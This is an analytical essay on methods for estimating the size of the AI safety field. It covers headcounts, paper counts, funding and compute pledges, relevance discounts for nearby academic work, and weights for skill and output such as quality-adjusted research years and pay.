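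OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none gave its own number. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 people "materially understates" how many work on reducing risks from advanced AI. Outsiders can't test that claim while the company keeps its figures private. But a count depends heavily on whether it treats safety as a job title or as part of other jobs. Six months earlier, McAleese had put the number at Anthropic at 40.

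McAleese's two lists include 105 people at these four companies. Replacing them with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total from 1,109 to 1,377. That total would mix two definitions of safety, but it suggests that better data on the companies wouldn't bring the count to several thousand. Most of the missing people would have to come from universities, from governments and from organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety.

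Trainees could also make up part of the difference. Research fellowships in AI safety were expected to produce 2,000–2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field. If a typical fellowship lasted three months, these graduates would add up to 500–625 full-time equivalents for the year. Hilton would have left them out because they were still learning, but McAleese included some people on such programmes in 2022.

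### Counting papers

Papers are easier to find than people. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research data project at Georgetown University, counted about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. ETO trained a machine learning model to recognise them in a database of hundreds of millions of articles. The safety articles made up about 2% of all AI research, and the number per year grew by 312% over the period.

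ETO used a very broad definition, covering anything commonly linked to the safety or security of AI, and it warns that the model sometimes includes articles that don't belong. The count also leaves out articles published only in Chinese and companies' unpublished research. It averages about 7,500 articles a year. If one person working full-time produced two articles a year, after dividing the credit among co-authors, producing that many would take 3,750 people, or six times McAleese's technical total for 2025. Both figures could be right, because most of these articles may have little to do with the risks that McAleese and Hilton had in mind.

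A paper count can help find what a list of organisations misses. ETO found that Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published the most safety-related articles. McAleese's list has 20 people at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and the reader from CHAI named Carnegie Mellon's responsible AI programme as a possible omission. An estimator could randomly sample articles from each university, count those that meet a narrower definition, and look up their authors.

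| Date | Figure | Method | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, 80,000 Hours | Under 100 people | Rough upper limit | No breakdown | No breakdown |
| 2022, McAleese | 277 technical, 86 other | Staff pages, enquiries, forum authors | Independent researchers and some students | Most academics outside the listed groups |
| January 2023, Hilton | 400 (200 to 1,000) | Average of three estimates | Time spent directly on existential risk | Trainees, indirect work, about 800 in complementary roles |
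| September 2025, McAleese | 620 technical, 489 other | Web search, then websites | Staff of AI safety organisations | Many academics, Chinese groups and company staff |
| March 2026, Olson | 373 people | Search of online profiles | Safety and security staff at four companies | Everyone else |
| 2026, 80,000 Hours | A few thousand people | Judgement | People focused on major AI risks | No breakdown |
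| 2018–2023, ETO | 45,000 articles | Machine learning classifier | Anything close to AI safety | Articles only in Chinese, unpublished work |

On 80,000 Hours' scale, a field of 400 people scores 6.8, one of 1,109 scores 5.9 and one of 3,000 scores 5.0. The disagreement over the count changes the score by less than two points, which is a close call on that scale. But under the simple formula, one more person adds more than seven times as much to a field of 400 as to one of 3,000.

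### Money

Estimates of funding are less detailed than the headcounts. In 2026 Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Probably well over half of that money comes from Coefficient Giving. If the total is $300 million, the field scores 5.0 on money, compared with 5.9 for McAleese's headcount. 80,000 Hours would use the lower score.

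Grants are easy to count twice. If a foundation gives $5 million to a fund, which passes it on to 50 researchers, a list of both sets of grants would total $10 million. A three-year grant also shouldn't count in full in the year it is announced. The safest method is to add up what the organisations doing the work spend in a year, because this counts each dollar once.

The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, but that figure doesn't show how much the institute spends in a year. Staff numbers are easier to compare. McAleese lists 75 people at the UK institute, 10 at its American counterpart and 50 at the European AI Office, together about 12% of his total.

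Companies may spend as much as the foundations, but they don't publish the figures. If we assume that each of the 373 people Glass.ai counted costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the four companies would spend about $190 million a year before paying for computing power. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to measure how much of the companies' research is about safety, but begins with a warning that the connection between its measure and the quantity of interest is doubtful.

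The gap between what is promised and what is delivered can be largest for computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to that amount and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Counting the pledge as spending in 2023 would have overstated the field's resources.

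OpenAI's pledge was for a share of the computing power it had at the time, which is easy to misread as a share of its computing power in later years. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the same amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. An estimate of the resources going into safety should use the computing power that researchers actually used each year.

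### Two cases at the edge of the count

Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Counting all of them would raise Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic from 119 to 269 and McAleese's total for the whole field by 14%.

Some of the 150 people probably belong in the count. 80,000 Hours lists information security as technical safety work because it helps prevent people from stealing an AI model and the model from copying itself out of the company. But privacy work protects customers, and reliability work can just mean keeping a service running. Under Hilton's rule, an engineer would count only for the time spent reducing existential risk. Glass.ai would probably count everyone in security. An outsider who doesn't know how the 150 people were divided should give a range from none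 to all of them, and state which rule produces each end.

How long the move lasts also matters. If all 150 did relevant work for three months and then went back to their products, they would add 37.5 full-time equivalents for that year, but a headcount taken during those months would show 150.

Every headcount also leaves out AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, although 80,000 Hours says that safety research already relies heavily on AI. There is no obvious way to count them. One agent may run for five minutes or for a week, and may start a hundred copies of itself that each do a small part of the job. Counting copies would make a field look much larger whenever someone divided a task into smaller pieces.

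An estimator could measure the work of AI agents by how long a person would have taken to do it. That would be closer to a full-time equivalent, but it would require judging which results were worth having, which a raw count is supposed to avoid. The cost of running the agents is simpler to record and belongs in the money total with other computing costs.

Leaving agents out of a headcount does no harm for some purposes. If agents double the output of everyone in the field, including the next person to join, that person's share of the total stays the same, as with any other change in average quality. The share is smaller for a newcomer who can't afford agents. Yearly headcounts also won't capture much of the growth in work if each researcher uses more agents every year.

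### How to make a count that others can repeat

The published counts are hard to compare mainly because each estimator made dozens of small decisions and recorded only some of them. These steps would let a second person get roughly the same number, or find exactly where they disagree.

1. Write down which risks and which kinds of work count before looking at any organisation. Test the rule on difficult cases, such as a security engineer at an AI company, a student on a fellowship and a professor who studies how models fail but never mentions catastrophe.

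2. Choose a period, such as the calendar year 2026, and count full-time equivalents over the whole of it. Someone who worked half time from July to December counts as a quarter.

3. Make at least two lists of organisations from different sources, for example grant records and the authors of papers, and search in Chinese as well as English. The overlap gives a rough idea of how many organisations both lists miss. Suppose one list has 70, the other has 60 and they share 42. The second list caught 42 of the 70 on the first, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all organisations, there are 60/0.6, or 100, of which the two lists together have found 88. The true number is probably higher, because well-known organisations tend to appear on both lists.

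4. For each organisation, record the total staff, the fraction whose work meets the rule, the source and the date. Then send the figures to the organisation and ask for corrections.

5. Count people outside these organisations separately. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers a possible model from its work on the people who build AI systems. It trained a classifier to recognise the relevant jobs in advertisements, and estimated the size of the workforce from a dataset of employee profiles. Job advertisements can't replace the profiles, because, as the research institute Epoch AI points out, a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet.

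6. Have two people apply the rule to the same sample without consulting each other, and publish how often they disagree. If they disagree about a third of the cases, the rule needs more work before anyone adds up the results.

7. Report researchers, support staff, trainees, money and computing power on separate lines. Readers can then leave out what they don't want, and nobody will count a salary once as a person and again as a grant.

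8. Keep the two kinds of error apart. If 20 organisations each have an error of up to 10 people in either direction, adding the errors gives 200, but if they are independent, the typical combined error is only about 45. A mistake in the definition affects every organisation at once, so it is better to show it by repeating the count with a narrower and a broader rule.

9. Publish the spreadsheet, and when making a new count, apply the new rule and the new list to the earlier year as well. The difference between the two years then measures growth in the field.

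## Discounting for relevance: work in nearby fields

Most headcounts of AI safety researchers leave out academics who study AI for other reasons, even though some of their results help safety researchers. If these academics were counted in full, they would far outnumber the people dedicated to safety. An estimator can include their useful work without this problem by giving them a relevance weight, so that each counts as only part of a researcher.

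Even a tiny weight matters when the neighbouring field is large. If 100 people work on a problem directly and 50,000 work nearby, giving the nearby work a weight of 0.002 doubles the effective effort. Few people could say confidently whether the right weight is 0.002 or 0.0002.

### Leech's model

In 2020 Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that academics in nearby fields contribute about as much to AI safety as the dedicated field does. He defined the dedicated field to include organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. Perhaps a third of the dedicated field's work took place at universities, and he left that third out of the academic total to avoid counting it twice.

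His argument depends on two overlaps. Some research that makes AI more capable also makes today's systems safer, and some research on today's systems will help to control far more advanced ones. Work on robustness is an example of the first overlap, because a system that breaks when its input is noisy is both less safe and less useful. Work on transparency, which means finding out what a trained system has learned, may be an example of both. Leech noted that transparency was a core part of 6 of the 11 proposals in a recent summary of proposals for aligning very advanced AI.

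He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. To find the share of their work that was relevant to safety, he used this formula:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, meaning the safety of present systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
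- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

Leech discounted capabilities work for both overlaps, but short-term safety work for only one. He then applied a further discount of 80%, so a unit of nearby academic work counts for a fifth of a unit of dedicated work. Because he wanted a lower bound, he set this discount high and ignored industry, other academic disciplines, and universities' advantages in senior staff, government funding and influence over policy.

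Leech put his own values in a linked model and told readers to replace them with their own before drawing conclusions. The values below are illustrative and are not his.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics in AI | 84,000 | 90,000 | 103,000 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| CS | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| S | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| SL | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Relevant share (SR) | 0.056% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
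| Equivalent number of academics | 47 | 810 | 5,562 |
| After the 80% discount | 9 | 162 | 1,112 |

Leech made several rough estimates of the size of the dedicated field. He counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of whom he knew to be full-time, and about 110 researchers in a review of work published in 2019. Compared with 110 dedicated researchers, the academics contribute less than a tenth as much in the low case, about one and a half times as much in the middle case and ten times as much in the high case. Leech was highly confident that academics made a notable contribution but had little confidence in any particular figure.

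The number of academics accounts for very little of this spread. SL matters most, because it multiplies both terms and nobody has measured it. There is some evidence on the rest of the formula. Using a broad definition of safety, the Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety articles made up about 2% of AI research. In the middle case, short-term safety work and capabilities work that overlaps with safety together make up 9%. Replacing 9% with 2% reduces the 162 academics to 36.

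The formula also makes it easy to apply the same discount twice. Leech relied on the overlaps to capture the difference between trying to solve a problem and helping by accident, though he doubted that they did. The 80% discount seems to partly cover the same difference. Somebody who sets SL at 10% because most of the work isn't aimed at advanced AI, and then takes off 80% for the same reason, gives the work a weight of 0.02 when they may have meant 0.1 or 0.2. It is safer to use SL only for the share of the work that helps at all, and the discount for how much less that share helps than dedicated work.

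### How large the discount should be

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought Leech had roughly a 30% chance of being about right. He thought the discount was more likely to be too small, because aligning advanced AI probably needs focused attention and people trying to do something else probably won't help much with its core problems. He suggested working backwards from each group's total contribution, and guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which he thought implied a discount much larger than 80%.

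The implied discount depends on how many academics get through the relevance filter. If 110 dedicated researchers do 70% of the valuable work, then

110 / (110 + wA) = 0.7

where A is the number of relevant academics and w is the weight of each. The academics together are therefore worth about 47 dedicated researchers. In the middle case, 810 academics share that contribution, so each has a weight of 0.058, which is a discount of 94%. But if 2% of AI research concerns safety and a tenth of that is relevant to advanced AI, A is only 180 and the discount is 74%. Shlegeris's 70% implies a discount above 80% only if more than about 236 academics get through the filter. He and Leech may therefore disagree less about how useful the relevant work is than about how much of it there is.

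Shlegeris also thought that Leech's examples undermined his case. Leech had listed nine safety-relevant contributions from academia over about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave, but had said that two pieces of work by the dedicated field in 2019 alone seemed more significant. Leech answered that he hadn't searched systematically, and that if even he could think of nine, there were probably many more. That is a fair defence of the number of examples, but doesn't explain why the two best came from such a small group in a single year.

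Leech agreed that weights based on value would be better than a headcount and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field's contributions. He identified another disagreement, over how much general skill in AI research carries over to alignment, and said he had assumed that much of it does. Shlegeris had the impression that most university safety researchers had supervisors without very good ideas about aligning advanced AI, so the larger supply of senior academics might not help much.

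Another commenter asked how much less useful research is when the researcher has never considered that AI could cause a catastrophe. The commenter thought the loss might be only 10% but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. A 10% loss would give the research a weight of 0.9, which is 45 times the weight of 0.02 that a 98% loss would give it. The commenter added that a large loss would be no reason to ignore academia, because persuading academics to work on the right version of a problem would then produce huge gains.

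The weight may also fall over time. One commenter expected past work in AI to have contributed a lot to alignment, because any specialised problem benefits from general tools and a well-developed field around it. As the field grows, it branches out, and a smaller share of new work is close to the problem. If this is right, a weight based on the past twenty years will be too high for the next thousand academics, unless alignment becomes one of the field's main interests.

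### Whether nearby work changes the ranking

Another objection is that nearby work, though helpful, may not matter, since almost every field has large related fields. One commenter said it would be odd to call animal welfare well supplied just because a huge number of academics study animals, even though their research is relevant to which animals are sentient and how farmed animals fare.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours made the point more precisely, arguing that nearby work makes AI safety a lower priority relative to other causes only if it adds proportionally more to AI safety than to them. Suppose 100 people work directly on one problem and 10,000 on another. If nearby work adds 150% to both totals, they rise to 250 and 25,000, and the second is still 100 times as large as the first. If it adds the equivalent of 150 people to the first and 1,000 to the second, the totals are 250 and 11,000,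 and the second is only 44 times as large.

Todd expected counting nearby work to make a bigger difference for causes that look very small. He thought it probably made AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, but perhaps not relative to global priorities research (the study of which problems matter most), which is also tiny. Very neglected causes are therefore somewhat less promising in general than a direct count suggests.

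Leech accepted that equal spillovers would leave the ranking unchanged, but thought the absolute amount mattered too. People planning their work in AI safety need to know whether thousands of academics are about to join them, because that affects which projects others would do anyway. He thought academia might eventually become much larger than the dedicated field. One critic of his other estimates strongly agreed with this forecast, if it included industry.

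Leech's model leaves out companies, which have turned out to be important. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, AI companies and well-resourced non-profits increasingly do the safety research that universities might have done. Leech noted that commercial AI research produced about a tenth as many papers as academic research. Including unpublished work could make the commercial total much larger.

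Asked whether this changed the priority of AI safety, Leech answered, "Probably not." In his view, even with the academics included, the field was still extremely small next to the investment in making AI more capable, and highly neglected for its importance. The estimates support his answer for choosing between causes: in the middle case, adding 162 academics to 110 dedicated researchers lowers the neglectedness score by only 0.8 points on the 80,000 Hours scale. The change matters more for someone choosing a topic within AI safety, because the next dedicated researcher adds about 60% less, and far less still on a topic that many academics already study.

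### Which topics the nearby work helps

A single relevance weight hides how unevenly nearby work is spread. One commenter on Leech's post was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics. The models often failed on unfamiliar images, so the team had to build more models to detect outliers and check that each scan showed the right part of the body. Every large company deploying such systems has a similar problem and a commercial reason to solve it. The commenter concluded that robustness was not neglected, and objected to how much effective altruist money went to it.

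The same commenter thought that over 90% of research on explaining AI models had very little value for understanding how they work. Most of it aims to increase users' trust, often without testing whether the trust is justified. If the commenter is right, SL for this topic is below 10%, even though Leech called transparency the most obvious case of overlap.

Academia's record therefore looks stronger or weaker depending on what counts as interpretability, a broad term for research on understanding AI models. In the comments on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one person argued that companies had made a disproportionate share of the progress on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal steps a model takes. The post's author replied that academics had made most of the important advances in interpretability as a whole, and named SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate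 how much each part of an input affected a model's answer. Both claims can be true. The weight an estimator gives SHAP and LIME will determine whether academia appears to lead the field or contribute little to it.

Nearby work on one topic can't always make up for a shortage on another. A commenter on Leech's post pointed out that two research agendas may be substitutes, in which case neglecting one does no harm, or complements, in which case both have to succeed. If safe AI requires both robustness and alignment, a thousand academics working on robustness do little to make up for a shortage of people working on alignment. Estimators should apply relevance weights topic by topic where they can, and add up the results only for topics that are substitutes.

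### Discounting inside dedicated organisations

The same reasoning applies to people already in the count. While making his own headcount, Leech found that many organisations one would expect to work mainly on existential risk from AI did not. One example is the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, where McAleese counted 25 people. A member of the centre estimated that only about a quarter of them, or six, were relevant.

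We can't tell from one centre how large the error is elsewhere. But if only a quarter of the 489 non-technical staff in McAleese's count were relevant, their number would fall to 122 and the field's total would fall from 1,109 to 742. This would raise the neglectedness score by about a third of a point.

The other 19 people in Cambridge shouldn't automatically count as zero, because some of their work may help indirectly. If an estimator gives a weight of 0.1 to a university researcher who studies how AI affects employment, someone doing the same research at the Leverhulme Centre should get 0.1 as well. Nineteen people at that weight would add about two to the six.

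The Stanford Center for AI Safety shows how much an organisation's name can matter. Leech used it as an example of nearby work because in 2020 it never mentioned very advanced AI or alignment, though it worked on many of the relevant topics. McAleese counted 20 people there at full weight, while Leech's 80% discount would reduce them to four. The centre's work may have changed in the five years between the two counts, but an estimator who combined the counts without checking could include the same people twice, once as academics and again as dedicated staff.

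### A precedent from biosecurity

80,000 Hours has applied a relevance discount to money as well. Its *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, which Gregory Lewis wrote early in the COVID-19 pandemic, deals with biological disasters bad enough to threaten civilisation, a threshold he put very roughly at the death of a tenth of humanity. He estimated that the world spent billions of dollars a year on biological risks in general, and that this was worth about $1 billion after a "guesstimated quality adjustment".

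To estimate American spending, he counted $1.6 billion for biosecurity and $1.6 billion for pandemic preparedness from the $14 billion health security budget for 2019, which gives the profile's figure of about $3 billion. He acknowledged that some of the money for general preparedness probably belonged in the total too.

Lewis explained the quality adjustment by picturing each existing programme as an arrow, rather than by listing weights. The arrow's length is the money the programme receives, and its direction shows how closely the programme matches the goal of preventing the worst disasters. In standard geometry, the useful part of an arrow is its length multiplied by the cosine of the angle between it and the goal. A $100 million programme pointing 60 degrees away from the goal would count as $50 million, and one at a right angle would count as nothing.

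Lewis thought most programmes were at least partly relevant, because disease surveillance, for example, can detect both small outbreaks and enormous ones. The weights depend on how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. Lewis excluded antibiotic resistance because a model of the worst case had it killing 100 million people over 35 years, which he didn't think could threaten humanity's future. Someone with a lower threshold would give more weight to spending on it.

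80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* repeats the $1 billion figure and adds that most of it comes from work that isn't explicitly aimed at the worst disasters but is unusually useful for preventing them. It also cites a 2024 estimate that the world spends about $130 billion a year on preventing and mitigating outbreaks. If $1 billion is still right, the average dollar of that spending has a weight below 0.01. If the total is instead the $3.2 billion of American spending alone, the average weight is about 0.3. A weight therefore can't be interpreted unless the estimator says which total it applies to.

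Discounting for relevance makes much more difference for preventing catastrophic pandemics than for AI safety. On the 80,000 Hours scale, $1 billion scores 4 and $130 billion scores about 0, so whether the problem looks moderately neglected or not neglected at all depends on the discount.

The biosecurity figure is also hard to compare with figures for other causes. Lewis observed that even a small relevant fraction of American biosecurity spending would exceed the tens of millions of dollars a year then going to AI safety. But the AI figure covered only dedicated work, while most of the $1 billion for biosecurity comes from nearby work. His conclusion probably holds under a fairer comparison. In the high case of the illustrative model, counting academics makes the AI safety field eleven times as large, so $30 million would become about $330 million, still less than the $1 billion for biosecurity.

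A field can also have gaps even when its adjusted total is large. When Lewis wrote, the Biological Weapons Convention, the main treaty against such weapons, had about three full-time staff and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's.

### Choosing between stated aims and results

An estimator can base a relevance weight on researchers' aims or on what their work has contributed. Stated aims are easier to check and are available before any results. They also help predict what researchers will do when the work that matters most for safety isn't the easiest to publish.

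But people can relabel work without changing it. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* suspected that a university given money for a professorship in the safety of advanced AI would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and add the words "AGI safety" to its press releases. A count by stated aim would then show growth that hadn't happened. It would also miss academics who solve part of the problem without mentioning it.

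Measuring results avoids both mistakes, but results take years to appear and somebody has to judge them. Leech thought that even a crude measure of what people achieve on the problem itself would greatly improve his model. Shlegeris's 70% is an estimate of this kind, though it is only one person's impression.

A reasonable rule is to weight work by its results once other researchers have had a few years to build on it, and by its stated aim until then. Looking at results matters more for neighbouring fields that could change the total more, because a small error in the weight applies to thousands of people.

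A sample is enough for a rough answer. Suppose an estimator draws 200 papers by dedicated researchers and 200 from a neighbouring field, all at least three years old, and removes the authors' names and any statement of why they did the work. Judges then decide which papers have helped with the problem. If 40 of the dedicated papers and 4 of the others have helped, a nearby paper is worth a tenth of a dedicated one. If both groups publish at similar rates, the 1,800 academics whose work concerns safety (2% of 90,000) count as 180 dedicated researchers. This weight replaces both SL and the 80% discount.

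Four useful papers are too few for a precise estimate. Sampling error alone means the true number of academics could be anywhere from about 50 to 460. A yes-or-no judgement also counts a breakthrough the same as any other useful paper. Judges could draw a larger sample from the neighbouring field, where useful papers are rare, and score each paper by how much it helped. If nobody has time for that, the estimator should count only dedicated work and allow for outside help in the solvability estimate, and do the same for every cause in the comparison.

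## Assigning weights for skill and output

Two people can work on equally relevant topics and get very different amounts done. Ability weights are meant to capture this difference, but they are harder to estimate than relevance weights because outsiders can usually find out what someone works on but not how well they do it. People making these estimates have tried to infer ability from roles, publications, pay and the opinions of other researchers. These methods can give very different results. For example, an engineer at an AI company might count as a tenth of a researcher by role but more than three by pay.

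### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, measures research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). It commissioned models that use this unit to help it choose between programmes for bringing people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) defines one QARY as a year of work, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability among machine learning researchers. The scientist works at peak productivity, stays in AI, and studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI models resist inputs designed to mislead them. The work also has to happen now, because later research counts for less.

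Anything that differs from this standard gets a different weight:

| | Weight |
|---|---|
| Research scientist | 1 |
| Professor | 10 |
| Engineer | 0.1 |
| PhD student | 0.1 |
| Research on adversarial robustness | 1 |
| Research on trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) | 10 |
| Research done a year from now | 0.8 |

Each weight is an exchange rate between different people's hours of work. A professor counts as 10 because the Center would trade ten hours of a scientist's work for one hour of work by an otherwise similar professor.

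For a person whose role and ability stay the same, the formula is

QARYs = role × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

where the integral adds up the person's work over the next 60 years. The benefit of a programme is the number of QARYs its participants produce with it, minus the number they would have produced without it.

In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates who would otherwise work on something irrelevant to safety. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who works on adversarial robustness from graduation in year 2 until year 60. The programme therefore produces 0.02 × 58, or 1.16, QARYs per student and 11.6 in total, which comes to 58 per $1 million. This example doesn't discount later work. The 20% yearly discount would cut the result to about 2.9 per $1 million, because most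 of the 58 years are far away.

The Center's estimates for real programmes bring in the weights in stages. These are the QARYs per $1 million after each stage:

| Programme | Cost and number of participants | Adding role | Adding ability and relevance | Adding time, productivity and staying in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
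| Student group at a top university | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

The programmes stay in the same order throughout, so counting participants would have been enough to rank them. The weights matter more for the size of the gaps between them. Stipends start level with the student group, are more than six times as good after the third stage, and end up about 2.4 times as good.

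Readers were more puzzled by the figures for paying researchers directly. Funding one talented scientist for one year, at a cost of $500,000, was estimated to produce 84 QARYs. One reader thought the funding might last as long as five years but still expected a much lower number. The modelling team replied that the scientist had ten times the average ability and moved from an irrelevant topic to trojans, which has a relevance of 10. Multiplying the two gives 100, which small discounts for time and productivity reduce to 84.

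A PhD student funded for five years came out at only 8.7. The student has the same tenfold advantages in ability and topic, but a role weight of 0.1 and about half the productivity of someone at their peak. The team's rough calculation was 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 12.5, where the last 0.5 is the time discount. More exact inputs lower the result to 8.7.

The reply explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the funded scientist's tenfold ability. The model gives participants in the student programmes an average ability of between 0.9 and 1.5. If the scientist had average ability, they would produce 8.4 QARYs, or about 17 per $1 million, and funding scientists would look slightly worse than the summer course instead of nine times better. Another reader looked for the factor of ten in the published code, found every ability setting equal to one, and got no answer in the thread.

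A third reader wanted to know which inputs were the Center's own views and which came from evidence. The Center used its staff's judgement and surveys of people who run such programmes, and acknowledged that it made most assumptions after "a short moment of thought". To justify valuing a scientist at ten times a PhD student, the team said the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. But scientists have had longer to collect them, so the gap in output per year should be smaller.

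To apply role weights to the whole field, suppose McAleese's 620 technical staff consist of 31 professors, 155 scientists, 217 engineers and 217 PhD students. Their effective effort is 310 + 155 + 21.7 + 21.7, or about 508. The professors, who are 5% of the staff, account for 61% of the effective effort. If a professor counts as 3 instead of 10, the total falls to 291. With the original weights, adding one engineer raises effective effort by about an eighth of the percentage by which it raises the headcount, because an engineer's weight is far below the average.

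Another problem with using QARYs to estimate neglectedness is that their time discount already partly reflects it. The Center defends the 20% discount partly by pointing out that young research areas grow quickly, so good work matters more while few others are doing it. Dividing by a total of discounted QARYs therefore uses the same argument twice. It is better to keep the weights for role and ability and leave out the time discount.

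QARYs also give no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, so they can't be used to weight most of the 489 non-technical people in McAleese's count.

### Publication records

People in the same role can differ widely in how much they publish. *Productivity differences fields of learning, and Lotka's law* (Kyvik, 1989) found that about 20% of tenured faculty at Norwegian universities produced 50% of the publications, and that the most productive half produced almost 85%. The differences were about as large in the humanities as in the natural, medical and social sciences. Adjusting for publication type and number of co-authors did not essentially change the comparison between fields.

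These shares can be turned into weights by dividing each group's share of the output by its share of the people. The top fifth produces 50/20, or 2.5 times the average. If AI safety researchers varied as much as Norwegian faculty, the 620 technical staff would look like this:

| Group | People | Weight if the average is 1 | Weight if the top fifth is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 124 | 2.5 | 1 |
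| Next 30% | 186 | 1.17 | 0.47 |
| Bottom half | 310 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Effective effort | | 620 | 248 |

Weighting for skill leaves the total at 620 if the average researcher counts as 1, however unequal the researchers are. Counting someone in the top fifth as 1 instead lowers the total to 248 and raises the neglectedness score on the 80,000 Hours scale by 0.8 points, although nobody has become less productive.

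The choice of scale doesn't change a newcomer's share of the total if the newcomer is weighted on the same scale. A person in the bottom half adds about 0.05% either way (0.30/620 or 0.12/248). Dividing by 248 but counting an average newcomer as 1 would make that person's contribution look 2.5 times as large as it is.

The total also depends on how exclusive the reference group is. Across Europe, about a tenth of academics produce about half of all research output. If the average member of that tenth counts as 1, the average academic counts as 0.2, and 620 people count as 124.

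A much older rule implies even larger differences. Lotka proposed in 1926 that the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n², so about 60% of authors would have only one paper. *How does prolific professors influence on the citation impact of their university* reports that most studies have found smaller differences. If Lotka's rule held exactly, it would be a poor basis for weights, because the average would depend on a few extreme cases. The average is about 3.2 papers if authors are limited to 100 papers each, and about 4.6 if the limit is 1,000.

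Publication records also exaggerate differences in ability, because some people are lucky. Suppose equally able researchers publish an average of two papers each over a few years, and their totals differ only by chance. If the totals follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random counts, the top fifth will have about 41% of the papers and the top half 77%. Over a period long enough to average ten papers each, the top fifth's share would be only about 29%. A weight for someone's future work should therefore be closer to the average than their past output suggests, especially if the record is short.

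The Center for AI Safety similarly thinks that estimates of ability could reasonably vary by several orders of magnitude once people have publication records, but that nobody can be nearly as confident before then.

In 2026 a first-year university student used the Norwegian figures in a calculator that estimates the value of a career in AI safety. The calculator gives a new researcher a productivity of 0.30 for the first two years, 0.70 for the next two and 0.80 after that, where 1 is the average for the field. The default career is short because the student assumed it would end when AI becomes as capable as people. Someone who works for 3.6 years produces 2 × 0.30 + 1.6 × 0.70, or about 1.7 quality-adjusted years.

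The 0.30 is the average output of the less productive half of the faculty, and the student assumed that most beginners fall in that half. But Kyvik studied people with tenure, and the output of an unproductive professor of 55 is weak evidence about the output of a productive graduate of 23. The number may be about right for a beginner, but only by coincidence.

The student later corrected other inputs. The calculator had credited Samotsvety, a forecasting group, with putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.75%, but its 2022 estimate was 25%. The student had also cited a forecast by the same group that doesn't exist, and warned that more of the numbers were probably wrong. Neither error affects the productivity figures. Even so, correcting the 0.75% would multiply the value of the career by about 33, while counting the beginner as an average researcher would only double it. (Commenters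 also raised the possibility that safety research does harm, which the calculator leaves out.)

Publication records are a particularly poor guide to people's contributions to AI safety because company researchers may not publish their work, and policy staff may have nothing to publish. A productive researcher can also write papers that are useless for safety. These records are better for estimating how much people differ than for deciding who should get high weights.

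### Pay

Economists can adjust for skill without judging each researcher. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. If AI safety organisations spend $300 million a year and a skilled worker earns $150,000, the field has 2,000 effective researchers, and a researcher paid $300,000 counts as two of them.

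Dividing spending by the skilled wage to count effective researchers makes sense where employers compete for productive people and pay them according to what they produce. It also avoids counting rising wages as growth. If spending goes from $100 million to $300 million while the skilled wage rises from $150,000 to $200,000, the number of effective researchers goes from 667 to 1,500. The field has grown by a factor of 2.25, although spending has tripled.

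Pay works less well for comparing people inside AI safety, because reducing the risk of catastrophe has no market price. AI companies pay for skills that make money, while some people at non-profits accept low pay because they care about the work. Suppose a researcher leaves a non-profit that pays $100,000, joins a company that pays $500,000 and continues the same project. Their weight, calculated as pay divided by $150,000, rises from 0.67 to 3.3.

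Research spending also includes equipment. If a team spends $15 million on computing power, this method adds 100 effective researchers. That may be fair if the computing power does as much for safety as 100 people would, but the wage bill alone is a better basis for counting people.

### Asking researchers to compare

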